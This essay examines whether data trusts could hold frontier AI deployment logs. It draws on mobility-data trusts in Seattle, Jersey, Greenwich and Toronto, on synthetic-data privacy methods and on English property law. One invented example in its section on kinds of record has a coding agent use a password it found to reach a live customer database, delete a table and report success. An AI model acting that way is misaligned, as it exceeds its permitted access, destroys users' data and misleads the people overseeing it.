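# Data trusts for the deployment logs of frontier AI systems

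## What a data trust is and what AI deployment logs contain

A data trust is an arrangement in which independent trustees decide who may use a body of data and on what terms, with a legal duty to act for others rather than themselves. Some data trusts are trusts in the strict legal sense, while others are set up through contracts or companies. Cities and transport bodies have used data trusts, or similar arrangements, to open up journey records held by private firms.

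Companies that build general-purpose AI systems keep private records of what people ask the systems, what the systems answer and do, and what goes wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes public and official knowledge of how companies deploy their most advanced models as limited, especially for systems that a company runs only in-house. It also acknowledges that companies sometimes need to withhold information to protect trade secrets. A data trust might address both concerns by having trustees hold the logs and release what the public needs. As of December 2026, nobody appears to run such a trust, so the case for one has to rely on what trusts have done with other data.

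### From family money to data

Suppose a woman gives a solicitor £60,000 to pay for her grandson's education. She is the settlor, who puts the property into the trust and sets its terms. The solicitor is the trustee, who holds the money in an account in the solicitor's name and decides when to pay a school or university. The grandson is the beneficiary, and he can take the solicitor to court if the solicitor spends the money on anything else.

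He can do so because the solicitor owes him a fiduciary duty, the duty to act loyally for another. In *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence explain that a trustee owes undivided loyalty, which is stricter than the ordinary duty of care to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Trustees may draw a fee, but they may not profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with the beneficiary's, and in a dispute they must show that they behaved properly. A trust can also serve a stated purpose instead of a person, and is then called a purpose trust.

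In a data trust, trustees look after data, or rights over data, instead of assets such as money. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, found several broad definitions in use and in October 2018 settled on its own: "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data". Under the ODI's model, people or organisations that hold data grant trustees some of their rights to control it, and the trustees decide who gets access and for what purposes. The ODI also wanted a data trust to have a clear purpose, a defined way of making decisions, a description of how it shares the benefits, and lasting funding. It counted as beneficiaries both the researchers and developers who get access and the people who gain from what they make, which is a much looser class than the single relative a family trust might name.

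In 2020 the ODI reworded its definition to say that a data trust "provides independent, fiduciary stewardship of data". Jack Hardinges, who led its work on data institutions, explained that the first version had only implied the fiduciary duty, which the ODI had come to see as perhaps the feature that sets data trusts apart. Many organisations already look after data for others. HiLo, for example, takes data from around 3,500 ships and returns safety analyses to the maritime industry. Its operations look much like a data trust's, but some such arrangements seemed to Hardinges to lack the fiduciary duty. UK Biobank comes closer. According to the ODI, it has looked after genetic data and samples from half a million people since 2006 as a charitable company with trustees.

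The new wording also dropped the phrase "legal structure". The ODI's lawyers had advised against using trust law, largely because they thought data could not be the property of a trust. The ODI concluded that other legal forms could impose the same independence and duties.

### Two ideas under one name

Lawrence suggested trusts for personal data in *The Guardian* in 2016. A year later, in their review for the UK government, *Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK*, Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti used "data trust" differently, to mean a repeatable set of terms and mechanisms to help organisations that hold data share it with organisations that want to build AI. The ODI and the government's Office for AI then worked with three groups of organisations on pilot trusts for data the groups had collected, and published the results in April 2019.

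Delacroix and Lawrence doubted that such frameworks had anything in common with legal trusts, and discussed them under a heading about "trust" as a marketing tool. In their own "bottom-up" version, individuals pool the rights that data-protection law gives them, such as the right to move their data elsewhere or, in some circumstances, to have a company erase it. Trustees exercise those rights for the whole group and bargain with the companies. The individuals are both settlors and beneficiaries, and anyone who dislikes how one trust is run can move to another.

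Delacroix and Lawrence also reject proposals to make the company that collects the data the trustee. The company has to earn money from the data for its shareholders, so it cannot give undivided loyalty to the people the data is about, just as a doctor who takes a commission on the drugs she prescribes cannot give it to her patients. By the same reasoning, an AI developer, the company that builds a model and runs it for users, could not be the trustee of its own logs. It could be the settlor, the party that places the logs in the trust. Hardinges quotes a similar suggestion from Keith Porcaro that companies place their user data in an irrevocable trust managed by a third party, perhaps a non-profit.

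Either idea could apply to AI, with users pooling their chat histories or a developer placing its logs with outside trustees. But users who volunteer their chats are a small, self-selected group, and they have no access to a developer's internal incident files. Only a trust with the developer as settlor, willingly or not, could cover all of the developer's records.

Practice has lagged behind the theory. In 2021 the ODI and the Aapti Institute surveyed 45 people who were building or studying data trusts and similar projects, for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body. GPAI's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* reports that projects typically delivered four or five of the six functions it sets out for a data trust. The part that practitioners found hard to put into practice was the role of the trustee, which is what makes a data trust a trust.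 This finding is more significant because the respondents were already committed to the field and generally optimistic about data trusts.

The field also hasn't agreed on whom the trustee works for. *PrivTru* (2025), a technical paper on the design of data trustees, requires the trustee to be an independent organisation with no interest in the data itself, and to manage the data in the interest of the "data sources", meaning the entities that have the data. For AI logs, that could easily mean the developer, and people who want public access to the logs would not consider a trust run in the developer's interest a success.

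### The nearest proposal for AI

The closest anyone has come to a data trust for frontier AI is a plan for training data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national public trust to control this data. The trust would scrape the internet, gather the ratings and examples that paid annotators produce, and license the result to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. The money would go to funds that support the writers, artists and others whose work was used to train the models. Trustees would manage the data on behalf of the public, though the paper leaves the details of their governance to future work.

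Much of the plan deals with cheating, since a developer could take the trust's data and quietly train on its own data as well. Chan and colleagues suggest planting secret pairs of inputs and outputs in the licensed data. A model trained on that data would reproduce the planted outputs, and the trust could test for them. To show that the developer used no other data, the trust would re-run selected parts of the training and compare the results. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the checks would be expensive and that there may be no known method of planting the pairs that meets all their requirements.

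Firms such as Google and Meta hold user data that nobody can scrape. This data is similar to deployment logs, and Chan and colleagues' plan includes two ways to get it. The trust could invite users to transfer their data, though users might not bother, or the government could order the firms to hand over its citizens' data. A trust could get a chatbot's records in the same two ways.

A log trust would have a weaker bargaining position than a training-data trust, which holds data that developers want and can withhold it. Chan and colleagues worry that this leverage will fade as models learn to generate good training data themselves. A log trust would start with no data, and developers hold all the logs it needs. Hall and Pesenti's trusts, like the training-data trust, were meant to move data to AI developers, whereas a log trust would have to get data from them. Neither proposal contains a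 mechanism designed for that.

### Four kinds of record

"Logs" covers several things that differ a good deal in what they reveal.

Telemetry is the least detailed kind of log data, consisting of counts and measurements without the full text. In an invented example, telemetry might show that in one week in March, users in Portugal sent 48,000 messages about medicines, the model refused 2% of them, and 310 ended in an error. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) is a real example, drawn from a sample of ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It breaks usage down by topic, country and users' stated age, and sorts messages by whether the user was asking for information, wanted a task done or was expressing a feeling. It leaves out business accounts and the coding product Codex, so it probably understates technical work. Counting messages by topic still requires access to the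 text, because a person or a program has to read a message to identify its topic.

Full conversation logs contain the text itself. Suppose a tenant pastes in a letter from her landlord, with both their names and the address, mentions that her son has asthma, and asks whether she may stop paying rent until someone deals with the damp. The model tells her she may, although the law where she lives doesn't allow it. Telemetry would record this only as a question about housing. Only the text shows the mistake, along with her name and her son's illness.

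Deployment logs also contain traces, which are step-by-step records of what an AI agent did, including the tools it called. In an invented example, a small firm tells its coding agent to fix a failing test. The trace shows that the agent opened fourteen files, ran the test, found a password in a configuration file, used it to connect to the live customer database, deleted a table that it took for test data, ran the test again and reported success. These contents are realistic. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026), which proposes a standard format for recording such runs, reports that transcripts from coding agents contain source code, file paths, and prompts that may include credentials. It adds that employers could use even simple tallies, such as how often each programmer's agent had to retry, for surveillance.

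An incident log is a record that somebody writes when an AI system causes harm or comes close to it. Suppose an AI system deletes 2,300 of a firm's customer records, and the firm restores them from a backup six hours later. The firm complains the next morning, and the developer writes a log that gives the model version, the time of the deletion, what was lost and restored, a probable cause, and what the developer changed. An incident log is short and contains its writer's interpretation of events. It exists only if someone noticed the problem and chose to write it down.

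No single company holds all of this information. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on outside bodies that would check AI systems, separates what the developer knows about how it built a system from what happens once people use it. Organisations that deploy the system hold much of the second kind of information, including operational logs and complaints, and often nobody collects it. If a hospital uses a model over the internet to draft discharge letters, the developer may have the request and the draft. Only the hospital can know whether a doctor corrected the draft and what happened to the patient, so a trust that collected every log the developer had would still lack that information.

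*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) explains why outsiders want the records. Logs of real use would let researchers study how people and models interact, build tests that resemble real use, and look for patterns across a whole sector. Courts might need them when someone comes to harm. Reuel and colleagues also say that in chains of companies like the hospital's, it is unclear which company should provide the data, and a developer that opened its logs might expose how its customer had built a product.

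### Three meanings of "public"

To share logs with the public can mean three quite different things.

Open publication means that anyone can download the records. Some conversations are already available this way because users donated them, and Reuel and colleagues cite ShareGPT and a project of the Allen Institute for AI as examples. They knew of no model provider that had made its own interaction data, or even privacy-preserving metadata about it, widely available. OpenAI has since released such metadata in its downloadable Signals tables, but not the interaction data itself.

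Access for vetted researchers lets selected people see more detail under conditions. The EU's Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms and search engines, gives researchers this kind of access to data from the largest services. The European Commission added ChatGPT to that group on August 31, 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vetted researchers will then be able to request data from OpenAI for work on systemic risks, such as those to elections or minors. It is uncertain how far this access will extend to ordinary chats. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, though much of what people do with it involves no search. They think there is a case that the chat function counts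 as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Unvetted researchers have a right only to data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface, which excludes private conversations.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) proposes a similar approach for agents, with anonymised transcripts and gated access for independent evaluators to address worries about trade secrets and privacy. However, the paper deals with test transcripts, which contain far less of other people's confidential information than records of customers using agents for work.

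The third possibility is to publish findings from closed data, so that the public gets the results but nobody outside the company sees a record. Signals also fits here with respect to the conversations behind its tables, since OpenAI describes the aim as an aggregated view and not the tracking of individuals. The Washington Post's *ChatGPT's most searched* (2025) reports that, for an earlier study of ChatGPT use, OpenAI had its own AI analyse the chats so that no human researcher had to read them. That study put "games and role play", a category that included treating the chatbot as a girlfriend, at 0.4% of conversations. Readers have to take the company's word for such a figure, because the company chose the question, defined the category and ran the count. A data trust could keep the conversations just as closed and have independent trustees decide which questions to study.

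A trust could work in any of these ways, or in different ways for different records. The choice affects how much can go wrong, because trustees can withdraw a researcher's access but cannot recall a file they have made public.

### The argument from analogy

The case for a data trust over AI logs carries a conclusion from journey records, where people have tried the model, to deployment logs, where they have not. Written out, it has six premises:

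1. Mobility trusts opened private data that was comparable to AI deployment logs.
2. Trustees can hold AI logs on trust, or under a contract or company that binds them in the same way.
3. The trustees can identify whom they serve.
4. They can separate trade secrets and personal details from what the public needs.
5. The harm from releasing the rest is bounded.
6. Law, money or self-interest can bring developers to supply the data.

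If all six premises hold, a data trust could give the public useful access to the logs with tolerable drawbacks. The premise about mobility provides a precedent, but a log trust might still work as an experiment without it. A log trust would have to meet the other five conditions regardless of how well the scooter and taxi cases turned out.

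## Data trusts for transport and mobility records

The argument from analogy starts from the premise that mobility trusts have opened private data comparable to AI logs. Four projects between 2017 and 2024 are relevant to this premise. A university in Seattle held trip records from three bike-share companies, and a trust in Jersey held journeys that volunteer cyclists recorded. The ODI studied a data trust for city services in the London borough of Greenwich, and a sister company of Google proposed one for a new district in Toronto, but neither project ever held any data. Seattle matters most for AI logs because it is the only case where private companies handed over records of their own customers.

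### Seattle: a university between the city and the companies

In July 2017 Seattle allowed three companies, LimeBike, ofo and Spin, to rent out dockless bikes, which riders unlock with a phone app and can leave almost anywhere. To get a permit to use the streets, the companies had to supply data. The Seattle Department of Transportation's *2017 Free-Floating Bike Share Pilot Evaluation Report* (2018) lists the required data: when and where each trip started and ended, a code for the bike and another for the rider, and the location of every bike waiting for a customer. The companies also had to send their riders a survey the city had designed.

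The city wanted to know, among other things, whether the bikes reached poorer neighbourhoods and connected people to public transport. Holding the trip records itself would have put riders' privacy at risk, because Washington State's Public Records Act obliges public bodies to give most of their records to anyone who asks, and trip records are hard to anonymise. Young, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, cite a study of mobile-phone data in which four points of time and place were enough to identify 95% of people. The companies also worried that competitors could request the records. Uber and Lyft had already gone to court to stop Seattle from releasing figures on their trips.

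Researchers at the University of Washington offered to hold the data instead. The city called their repository the Transportation Data Collaborative, while Young and colleagues, who helped build it, call it the Collaborative Data Trust. Young (2020) reports in *Access, Accountability, and Ownership in Government Use of Proprietary Systems* that the three companies could send their data to either the city or the university, and all chose the university.

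According to Young, the team relied on a public records exemption that covers research data only if an agency obtained it within the past five years and disclosure "would produce private gain and public loss". The team's lawyers thought the bike data qualified, but the companies' protection depended on a court agreeing with them. That protection was more limited than the news site GeekWire suggested when it explained the appeal by reporting that the university's research is not subject to public records requests.

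Legally, the repository was a set of contracts. Under a data sharing agreement, a company promised to supply specified data of a specified quality, and allowed the researchers to clean it, link it to other companies' data and prepare it for release. Both sides could seek a remedy if someone disclosed the data without permission. The companies' lawyers reviewed the agreements closely, and the parties meant them to last.

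A data use agreement covered new uses of data that the university already held. For example, the city might want to know whether commuters were cycling from a new railway station to their offices. If the sharing agreement did not allow this study, the university and the companies had to approve it in a data use agreement. They revisited these agreements regularly, since each new dataset made new questions possible. A third contract, with the city, covered what the university would report.

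The companies therefore kept a say in new uses of their data. The university was independent of the city and had no stake in the bike business, but it lacked a trustee's power to decide alone who could use the data and for what. An AI developer with the same rights as these companies could block a study of its own model's failures.

The university's institutional review board, the ethics committee that protects research subjects, also had to approve the repository. Young drafted the application, a security plan, a privacy policy and a plan for answering records requests. She and Jan Whittington, one of the project's leaders, needed more than 18 months of meetings to get every required agreement at the university, including from its lawyers in the state attorney general's office.

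By default, outsiders would receive only synthetic data: artificial trips that follow the statistical patterns of the real ones. Anyone who needed the real records would have to sign a data use agreement. Researchers could test their methods on the artificial trips before deciding whether to sign one.

Publishing simple totals would not have protected the companies well enough. If only two companies serve a city, either can subtract its own trips from the total to learn the other's. Young and colleagues wanted a way to remove particular patterns from the data, such as the effect of one company's marketing, and keep the rest.

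### How the synthetic data works

They used a method that Rodriguez, Salimi and colleagues had developed in *MobilityMirror* (2018), with Seattle's bike data as a main example. Company A, for instance, might have advertised heavily to women and not want company B to see whether the advertising worked. The table shows the method's four steps applied to some invented trips on two routes.

| Route | Company | Riders | Real trips | Adjusted | With noise | Sampled |
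|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown to Ballard | A | Women | 90 | 75 | 77 | 80 |
| Downtown to Ballard | A | Men | 60 | 75 | 74 | 71 |
| Downtown to Ballard | B | Women | 10 | 25 | 22 | 19 |
| Downtown to Ballard | B | Men | 40 | 25 | 26 | 28 |
| University District to Fremont | A | Women | 8 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| University District to Fremont | A | Men | 32 | 32 | 30 | 33 |
| University District to Fremont | B | Women | 12 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
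| University District to Fremont | B | Men | 48 | 48 | 51 | 49 |

First, the researchers count the real trips for each combination of origin, destination, company and type of rider. From Downtown to Ballard, women made 90 of company A's 150 trips, or 60%, but only 10 of company B's 50, or 20%. Anyone who saw these counts could tell that A was much more popular with women.

Next, they adjust the counts to remove the link between company and gender on each route. To get the new number of trips by women on A's bikes, they multiply A's trips on the route (150) by women's trips on the route (100) and divide by all trips on the route (200), which gives 75. After the same calculation for the other combinations, women make half of each company's trips. The route still has 200 trips, including 150 on A's bikes and 100 by women.

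On the second route, women made 20% of the trips with both companies, so the adjustment leaves those counts unchanged. It also preserves the difference between the two routes, which may well matter to a transport planner. In Rodriguez and colleagues' terms, the adjustment reduces the "conditional mutual information" to zero, which means that if you already know the route, you can't learn anything more about the rider's gender from the company. If the counts also record the time of day, the method splits each adjusted count between morning and evening in the same proportions as the real count.

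The third step adds a small random number to each count to meet differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. A number called epsilon, or the privacy budget, sets the limit. Adding or removing one record may change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^epsilon. The table assumes an epsilon of 0.5, which allows a factor of about 1.65 and calls for noise that averages two trips in size. An error of two trips is small for a count of 75 but large for a count of 8. Budgets add up across releases, so two releases at 0.5 give no more protection than one at 1.

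Finally, the researchers draw artificial trips at random, in proportion to the noisy counts. These counts add up to 301, so each draw has a 77 in 301 chance of being a trip by a woman from Downtown to Ballard on one of A's bikes. The last column shows one possible result of 300 draws.

The privacy guarantee applies to each record, here a single trip, so it protects frequent riders much less than occasional ones. One rider code in the Seattle data had 904 trips. Young and colleagues adjusted the counts before adding noise, as in the table. With that order, one extra trip shifts all four adjusted counts on its route, which makes the guarantee harder to interpret. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore added the noise first in their own tests.

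Rare trips cause another problem. The bike data had more than 2.5 million possible combinations of attributes, many of which had no trips. If a table listed only the combinations that occurred, any rare one in it would prove that somebody made that trip. Rodriguez and colleagues show that no differentially private method can produce such a table. Their algorithm includes some combinations with no trips and drops real ones whose noisy counts fall below a threshold. At some of the strictest settings, the threshold exceeded every count, so the algorithm returned nothing.

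Rodriguez and colleagues tested how much the adjustment distorts real data, using bike trips in Seattle and taxi trips in New York. They compared the distortion with the differences that arise by chance when the same data is resampled. Their distance measure runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The adjustment shifted the detailed taxi data by 0.024, less than the 0.030 expected by chance, but it shifted the bike data by 0.15, more than the 0.085 expected.

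The bike result led the researchers to an error in the data. Only one company had properly recorded riders' gender, and the other two companies' data contained default values, so company and gender looked far more closely linked than they were. In a separate test on artificial trips with a strong link built in, removing the link distorted the data by 0.42, almost six times what chance would produce. The method distorts the data more when the link it has to remove is stronger. It did better on simple totals of trips between neighbourhoods, where the distortion stayed below the chance level for both bikes and taxis.

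A bigger worry is that the same tool can hide what the public ought to see. One reason Rodriguez and colleagues give for using it is that a company may not want to appear to spread a gender bias. But a city that suspected company B of neglecting women could not use the adjusted counts above to find out. Similarly, an AI developer could ask trustees to remove the link between a model's version and its rate of harmful answers, and the synthetic data would then make a dangerous version look as safe as the others. Young and colleagues let the data's owner choose which link to remove, but trustees of AI logs would have to make that choice themselves.

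The method also needs records that fit into a table of counts. Telemetry does, but the text of a conversation doesn't.

### What Seattle learned and what the public saw

The companies sent their data to the university every week, and the university sent combined reports to the city. The public got the Washington State Transportation Center's *TDC Bike Share Evaluation Report* (2018), a long document of tables and maps. It lists 468,976 trips under 137,214 rider codes between July 17 and the end of 2017, and puts average use at 0.84 trips per bike per day. Most of the detail is by neighbourhood, and some figures are given only as ranges, such as 0 to 100 bikes available in the district of Yesler Terrace on an average day in December.

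This was enough for the Seattle Department of Transportation to find that the bikes had covered the whole city and were well used in several neighbourhoods it considered high priorities, but that the far north and south had few bikes and little ridership. On that basis, it recommended continuing the scheme and requiring companies to keep bikes available in underserved areas.

The university and the companies disagreed about fleet size, which the permit capped each month but did not define. The companies counted the bikes available for hire, while the university at first counted every bike ever put on the street, including those since lost, broken or taken into storage. The city concluded that the companies' figures were more accurate. The university acknowledged in its report that only fieldwork could show whether the data matched the bikes on the street. Trustees of AI logs would have a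 harder problem, because they would have no equivalent way to count the conversations that a developer left out.

Researchers on the university's team also used the trip records to study bias and fairness in transport. Young calls the collaborative a partial success, and notes the irony of helping companies protect their trade secrets to get researchers more access. She worked on the project herself, and most of the evidence on Seattle comes from people who did.

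By 2019 the university was in talks with other cities about the model. Seattle kept the data requirement after the pilot ended. The Seattle Department of Transportation's *SDOT Mobility Data Guidelines* require bike-share operators to supply trip and vehicle data in a standard format that Los Angeles created for operators to send data to cities. The City of Seattle's *Scooter and Bike Share* page has a public dashboard of trips and fleet sizes. Seattle imposed the obligation to share through the permit, which a city can do with or without a trust.

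### Jersey: a trust in law, with volunteers

Jersey, a self-governing island in the English Channel with a large trust industry, ran a pilot called LifeCycle from March 1, 2023 to December 13, 2024. Digital Jersey, the island's digital economy agency, led it with the data-protection regulator. Digital Jersey's *Jersey Data Trusts* (2023) describes LifeCycle as the first data trust to use a legally valid trust, whereas earlier ones relied on contracts or companies.

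The data came from volunteer cyclists. The trustee lent each of them a bicycle light with sensors, made by the Northern Irish company See.Sense, and provided an app for reporting dangers and bad roads. When switched on, the light took readings up to 800 times a second and detected braking, swerving, collisions and rough surfaces. The cyclists could choose which journeys to log.

LifeCycle was a non-charitable purpose trust. Its purposes included building a database on cycling in Jersey, sharing it with third parties on request, and publishing whatever findings the trustee saw fit, partly to make cycling easier and safer. The trustee was a company set up for the job and run by Icecap, a professional administrator. A second firm, JTC Trustees, had a duty, as enforcer, to hold the trustee to the trust's purposes. Jersey's financial regulator supervises both firms.

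The trustee decided on requests for data, not the cyclists or Digital Jersey. It paid See.Sense to turn the journeys from March 2023 to April 2024 into five reports on topics such as popular routes and road safety. It then invited eligible organisations to apply for the reports, and two applied successfully, according to Digital Jersey's *LifeCycle Data Trust* (2024). The government's infrastructure department used the reports in transport planning and road-safety analysis, and two of its officials could combine the maps with the department's own data. The parish of St Helier, which contains the island's capital, used the reports to plan infrastructure.

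Digital Jersey's web page on the project puts the number of cyclists with lights at 500 and describes the trust as sharing insights only with trusted organisations. Digital Jersey's final case study, however, counts 296 cyclists and contains findings that the trustee released to everyone. The cyclists had ridden more than 140,000 kilometres, filed over 1,000 reports and identified 53 potholes. Maps showed where drivers had passed too close and where cyclists had braked or swerved.

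To protect the riders, the route maps left out any route that fewer than five people had used. On the maps, men appeared to ride all over the island and women mainly on the main roads. But women made up only 38% of the group, so fewer of their routes reached the five-person minimum. Digital Jersey recognised that the difference might come entirely from the small number of women's journeys. A similar rule for AI logs would hide rare events, including many of the worst failures.

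When the pilot ended, the trustee gave the remaining data and the lights to the trust's beneficiaries and deleted all the raw personal and journey records. Digital Jersey said it would publish a further report in 2025 on the lessons. Its case study comes from the project's main sponsor and does not give the cost of the trust, even though 14 organisations took part, about one for every 21 cyclists. BBC's *AI data experiment helping miscarriage research* reports that Digital Jersey is also working with the University of Southampton on a data trust to improve treatment after pregnancy loss.

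LifeCycle shows that professional trustees can run a data trust from start to finish. It provides little evidence about whether a trust can obtain data from companies, because the cyclists had chosen to take part, wanted better roads and had no trade secrets to protect. The data also did not exist until the trust handed out the lights.

### Greenwich: a study without a trust

The Greenwich project was one of the three pilots that the ODI and the UK government ran in early 2019. The borough and the Greater London Authority examined whether a data trust could improve public services by opening up city data. The law firm Pinsent Masons, which worked on two of the pilots, lists energy use, parking space occupancy and the availability of electric car charging bays among the data involved. Much of this data describes places and equipment, but a household's energy use can reveal when people are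 at home.

The pilot ended on March 31, 2019 and produced advice but no operating trust. No trustee took over the data, and no outsider gained access to it. The pilot is relevant to AI logs mainly because the ODI, drawing lessons from the three pilots, called UK trust law "inappropriate" for data trusts.

Four years later, LifeCycle set up a trust under Jersey's trust law, which the ODI had advised against. Digital Jersey argues that a trust is simpler than a web of contracts, and that rights in data held in trust bind everyone, not just the parties to an agreement. The pilot was short and the cyclists took part willingly, so nobody had much reason to challenge that view in court.

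The ODI also suggested that competition regulators look into making data trusts compulsory in some cases. This may be the more useful idea for records that companies would rather keep to themselves, but none of the three pilots tested it.

### Toronto: a trust that the company designed

In October 2017 Sidewalk Labs, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, won a competition to plan Quayside, a 12-acre site on Toronto's waterfront. The agency in charge, Waterfront Toronto, belonged to the city, provincial and federal governments. Sidewalk Labs wanted to use sensors in streets and buildings to help manage things like traffic and energy, which raised the question of who would control the data.

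Sidewalk Labs' master plan of June 2019 proposed an Urban Data Trust. The trust would oversee "urban data", meaning data collected in streets, parks, shops and similar places, where it is hard to ask everyone for consent. It would not oversee data that people gave a company directly, for instance through an app. Any organisation that wanted to collect urban data, including Sidewalk Labs itself, would have to describe the benefits and privacy risks and get the trust's approval. The trust would begin as a non-profit with a five-member board, and might later become a public body. Like Seattle's collaborative, it would not be a trust in the legal sense. The organisations that collected the data could continue to hold it, so the trust would have worked more like a licensing authority than a custodian.

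Opposition had started before the master plan appeared. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, resigned as an adviser to Sidewalk Labs in October 2018, when she learned that other companies in the district would not have to remove identifying details as they collected data. Other critics objected that a private company was designing the body that would regulate it, and that Canada already had privacy laws and public officials to enforce them. It was also unclear what authority a private non-profit would have over companies that ignored it.

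On October 31, 2019, Sidewalk Labs agreed to drop the trust and leave data governance to public bodies under existing law. It abandoned the whole project in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty during the pandemic. The pandemic cannot explain the trust's failure, which came months earlier. An AI developer that designed a trust for its own logs could expect much the same suspicion, even if the design were good.

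### The four cases side by side

Seattle's data trust was legally a set of contracts rather than a trust. It got records from private companies because the city controlled something they needed. Jersey's data trust was a legal trust, and its data came from consenting volunteers. Nobody has yet put companies' records under a legal trust whose trustees decide alone. Neither Seattle nor Jersey published raw records. The public received tables, maps and totals, while public bodies or researchers under contract got closer access.

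The first premise therefore holds only in a weak form. Seattle is a fair precedent for publishing findings from closed company data similar to the telemetry that AI developers hold, but none of the four projects gave access to anything like a full conversation or an agent's trace.

| | Seattle | Jersey | Greenwich | Toronto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied data, and why | Three bike-share companies, to get a city permit | 296 cyclists, as volunteers | Nobody; a study of public-service data | Nobody; the plan covered sensor data from public places |
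| Who held it | A university | A trustee company run by a regulated firm | No one | No one; under the plan, collectors could keep their data |
| Legal form | Contracts | Non-charitable purpose trust with an enforcer | None; the ODI advised against trust law | Proposed non-profit, not a trust in law |
| Who got what | City: combined reports. Team researchers: trip records. Public: tables and maps | Two public bodies: detailed reports. Public: maps and totals | Public: reports on the idea | Public: the proposal |
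| How it ended | Pilot ended; the city kept the data requirement in later permits | Closed on schedule in December 2024; trustee deleted raw records | Finished in March 2019 without a trust | Company dropped the trust in October 2019 and the project in May 2020 |

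## Whether logs can be held on trust

The argument's second premise is that trustees can hold AI logs on trust, or under a contract or company that binds them in the same way. Jersey's LifeCycle pilot put cycling data under a trust, but the lawyers who advised the ODI in 2019 thought such a trust was legally impossible.

### The property objection

The ODI's *Data trusts* (2019) argues that nobody can hold data on trust, because a trust needs property for the trustee to hold and data "is not capable of constituting property in the legal trust sense". Two law firms, BPE Solicitors and Pinsent Masons, wrote the report with Chris Reed of Queen Mary University of London. They believed data was not trust property in any legal system that has trusts.

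A trust needs property because the trustee's duties have to apply to something. For example, a solicitor who holds £60,000 for a grandson's education owes the grandson duties about that money. Without the money, a court would have no property to protect.

English judges have said for decades that information is not property. Lord Upjohn said so in *Boardman v Phipps* (1967), reasoning that information is normally open to anyone who can read or hear it. In *Oxford v Moss* (1978), a court held that a student who obtained an exam paper in advance could not be guilty of stealing the information in it. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), a firm that managed a subscriber database refused to give its client access until the client paid its bill. A garage may keep a car until the owner pays for repairs, but the Court of Appeal held that this right does not extend to digital files, because they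 are not tangible property. Lord Justice Floyd explained that the law treats the physical medium, and the rights that information may give rise to, as property, but has never treated the information itself that way.

There are good reasons for the rule that information is not property. Suppose a journalist reports on a leaked log in which a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. If the information in the log were property, its owner might be able to sue everyone who repeated the story.

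### Why the objection fails

Three replies appeared within months, and none of them needs information to be property.

Delacroix and Lawrence argue that what a trustee holds is always a right. When a solicitor banks £60,000 for a client, for example, the solicitor holds a right to have the bank pay out money, and courts routinely accept that the solicitor holds this right on trust for the client. Trustees also hold company shares, which are rights against a company, and copyrights, which are rights to stop people copying. So it doesn't matter that data is intangible or easy to copy. The exceptions are rights too closely tied to one person, such as the right to vote or, in a Canadian case, a licence to practise dentistry.

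*The Basics Of Private And Public Data Trusts* (Lau, Penner and Wong, 2019) begins with an example in which Alice emails a file to Bob. Her computer sends instructions for making a second file on his, and she keeps the original, so legally she has transferred nothing. But she could transfer ownership of a USB stick with the file on it, or give Bob a contractual right to see her files, and Bob could hold either the stick or the right on trust.

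Lau and colleagues give the example of a phone company that knows where its customers go and a transport company that knows how people use its trains. The companies want to combine their data, so each gives a trustee a contractual right of access to its records, and these rights become the property of the trust. Lau and colleagues think this is more plausible than handing over files when the data keeps growing, as AI logs do. However, their trustee takes instructions from the companies, which a log trust could not allow.

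The property lawyer Ben McFarlane points out in *Data Trusts and Defining Property* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019) that whether a right counts as "property" can depend on the legal question. Suppose A owes B £100 under a contract. B's right to the money is property in the sense that B can hold it on trust for someone else, but not in the sense that B can sue any stranger who interferes with it, even one who is not at fault. Judges have reason to treat the two questions differently, because making strangers liable restricts everybody's freedom, whereas a trust mainly restricts the trustee. By this reasoning, *Oxford v Moss*, which settles a question about theft, and *Your Response*, which settles one about unpaid bills, do not rule out a data trust.

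McFarlane says, however, that a trust must relate to a specific right that the trustee holds, and that a mere freedom, like the freedom to walk down the street, probably does not count. A developer's freedom to read its own logs looks like a mere freedom. So a developer could not create a trust simply by declaring that it holds "the logs" for the public. It would have to specify which rights it was putting into the trust.

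These replies seem convincing, and the second premise holds if it is about rights in logs. But the strength of a trust depends on the rights held in it. McFarlane notes that if a bank pays a solicitor's client money to a stranger, the solicitor has no claim against the stranger, because the solicitor's right was only against the bank. Similarly, trustees with a contractual right to see a developer's logs could sue the developer for breaking the contract, but could not normally demand the logs from someone who bought them.

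### What a developer could put into a trust

A developer could give trustees a copy of its logs and several kinds of rights, and its users could add rights of their own. The developer would still have the original logs. The table shows how much control the copy and each right would give the trustees over those originals.

| What the trustees receive | What they can do with it | Control over the original logs |
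|---|---|---|
| A copy on their own drives | Study the copy and keep others away from the drives | None |
| Copyright and database rights | Stop people copying whatever the rights cover | Some, because the developer would need permission to copy its own logs |
| Rights of confidence | Stop people who received the logs in confidence from passing them on | Little |
| Contractual rights against the developer | Demand new logs, inspections and the preservation of old logs | As much as the contract gives, but only against the developer |
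| Users' rights to their own data | Request the data of each user who joins | Little, apart from having some data erased |

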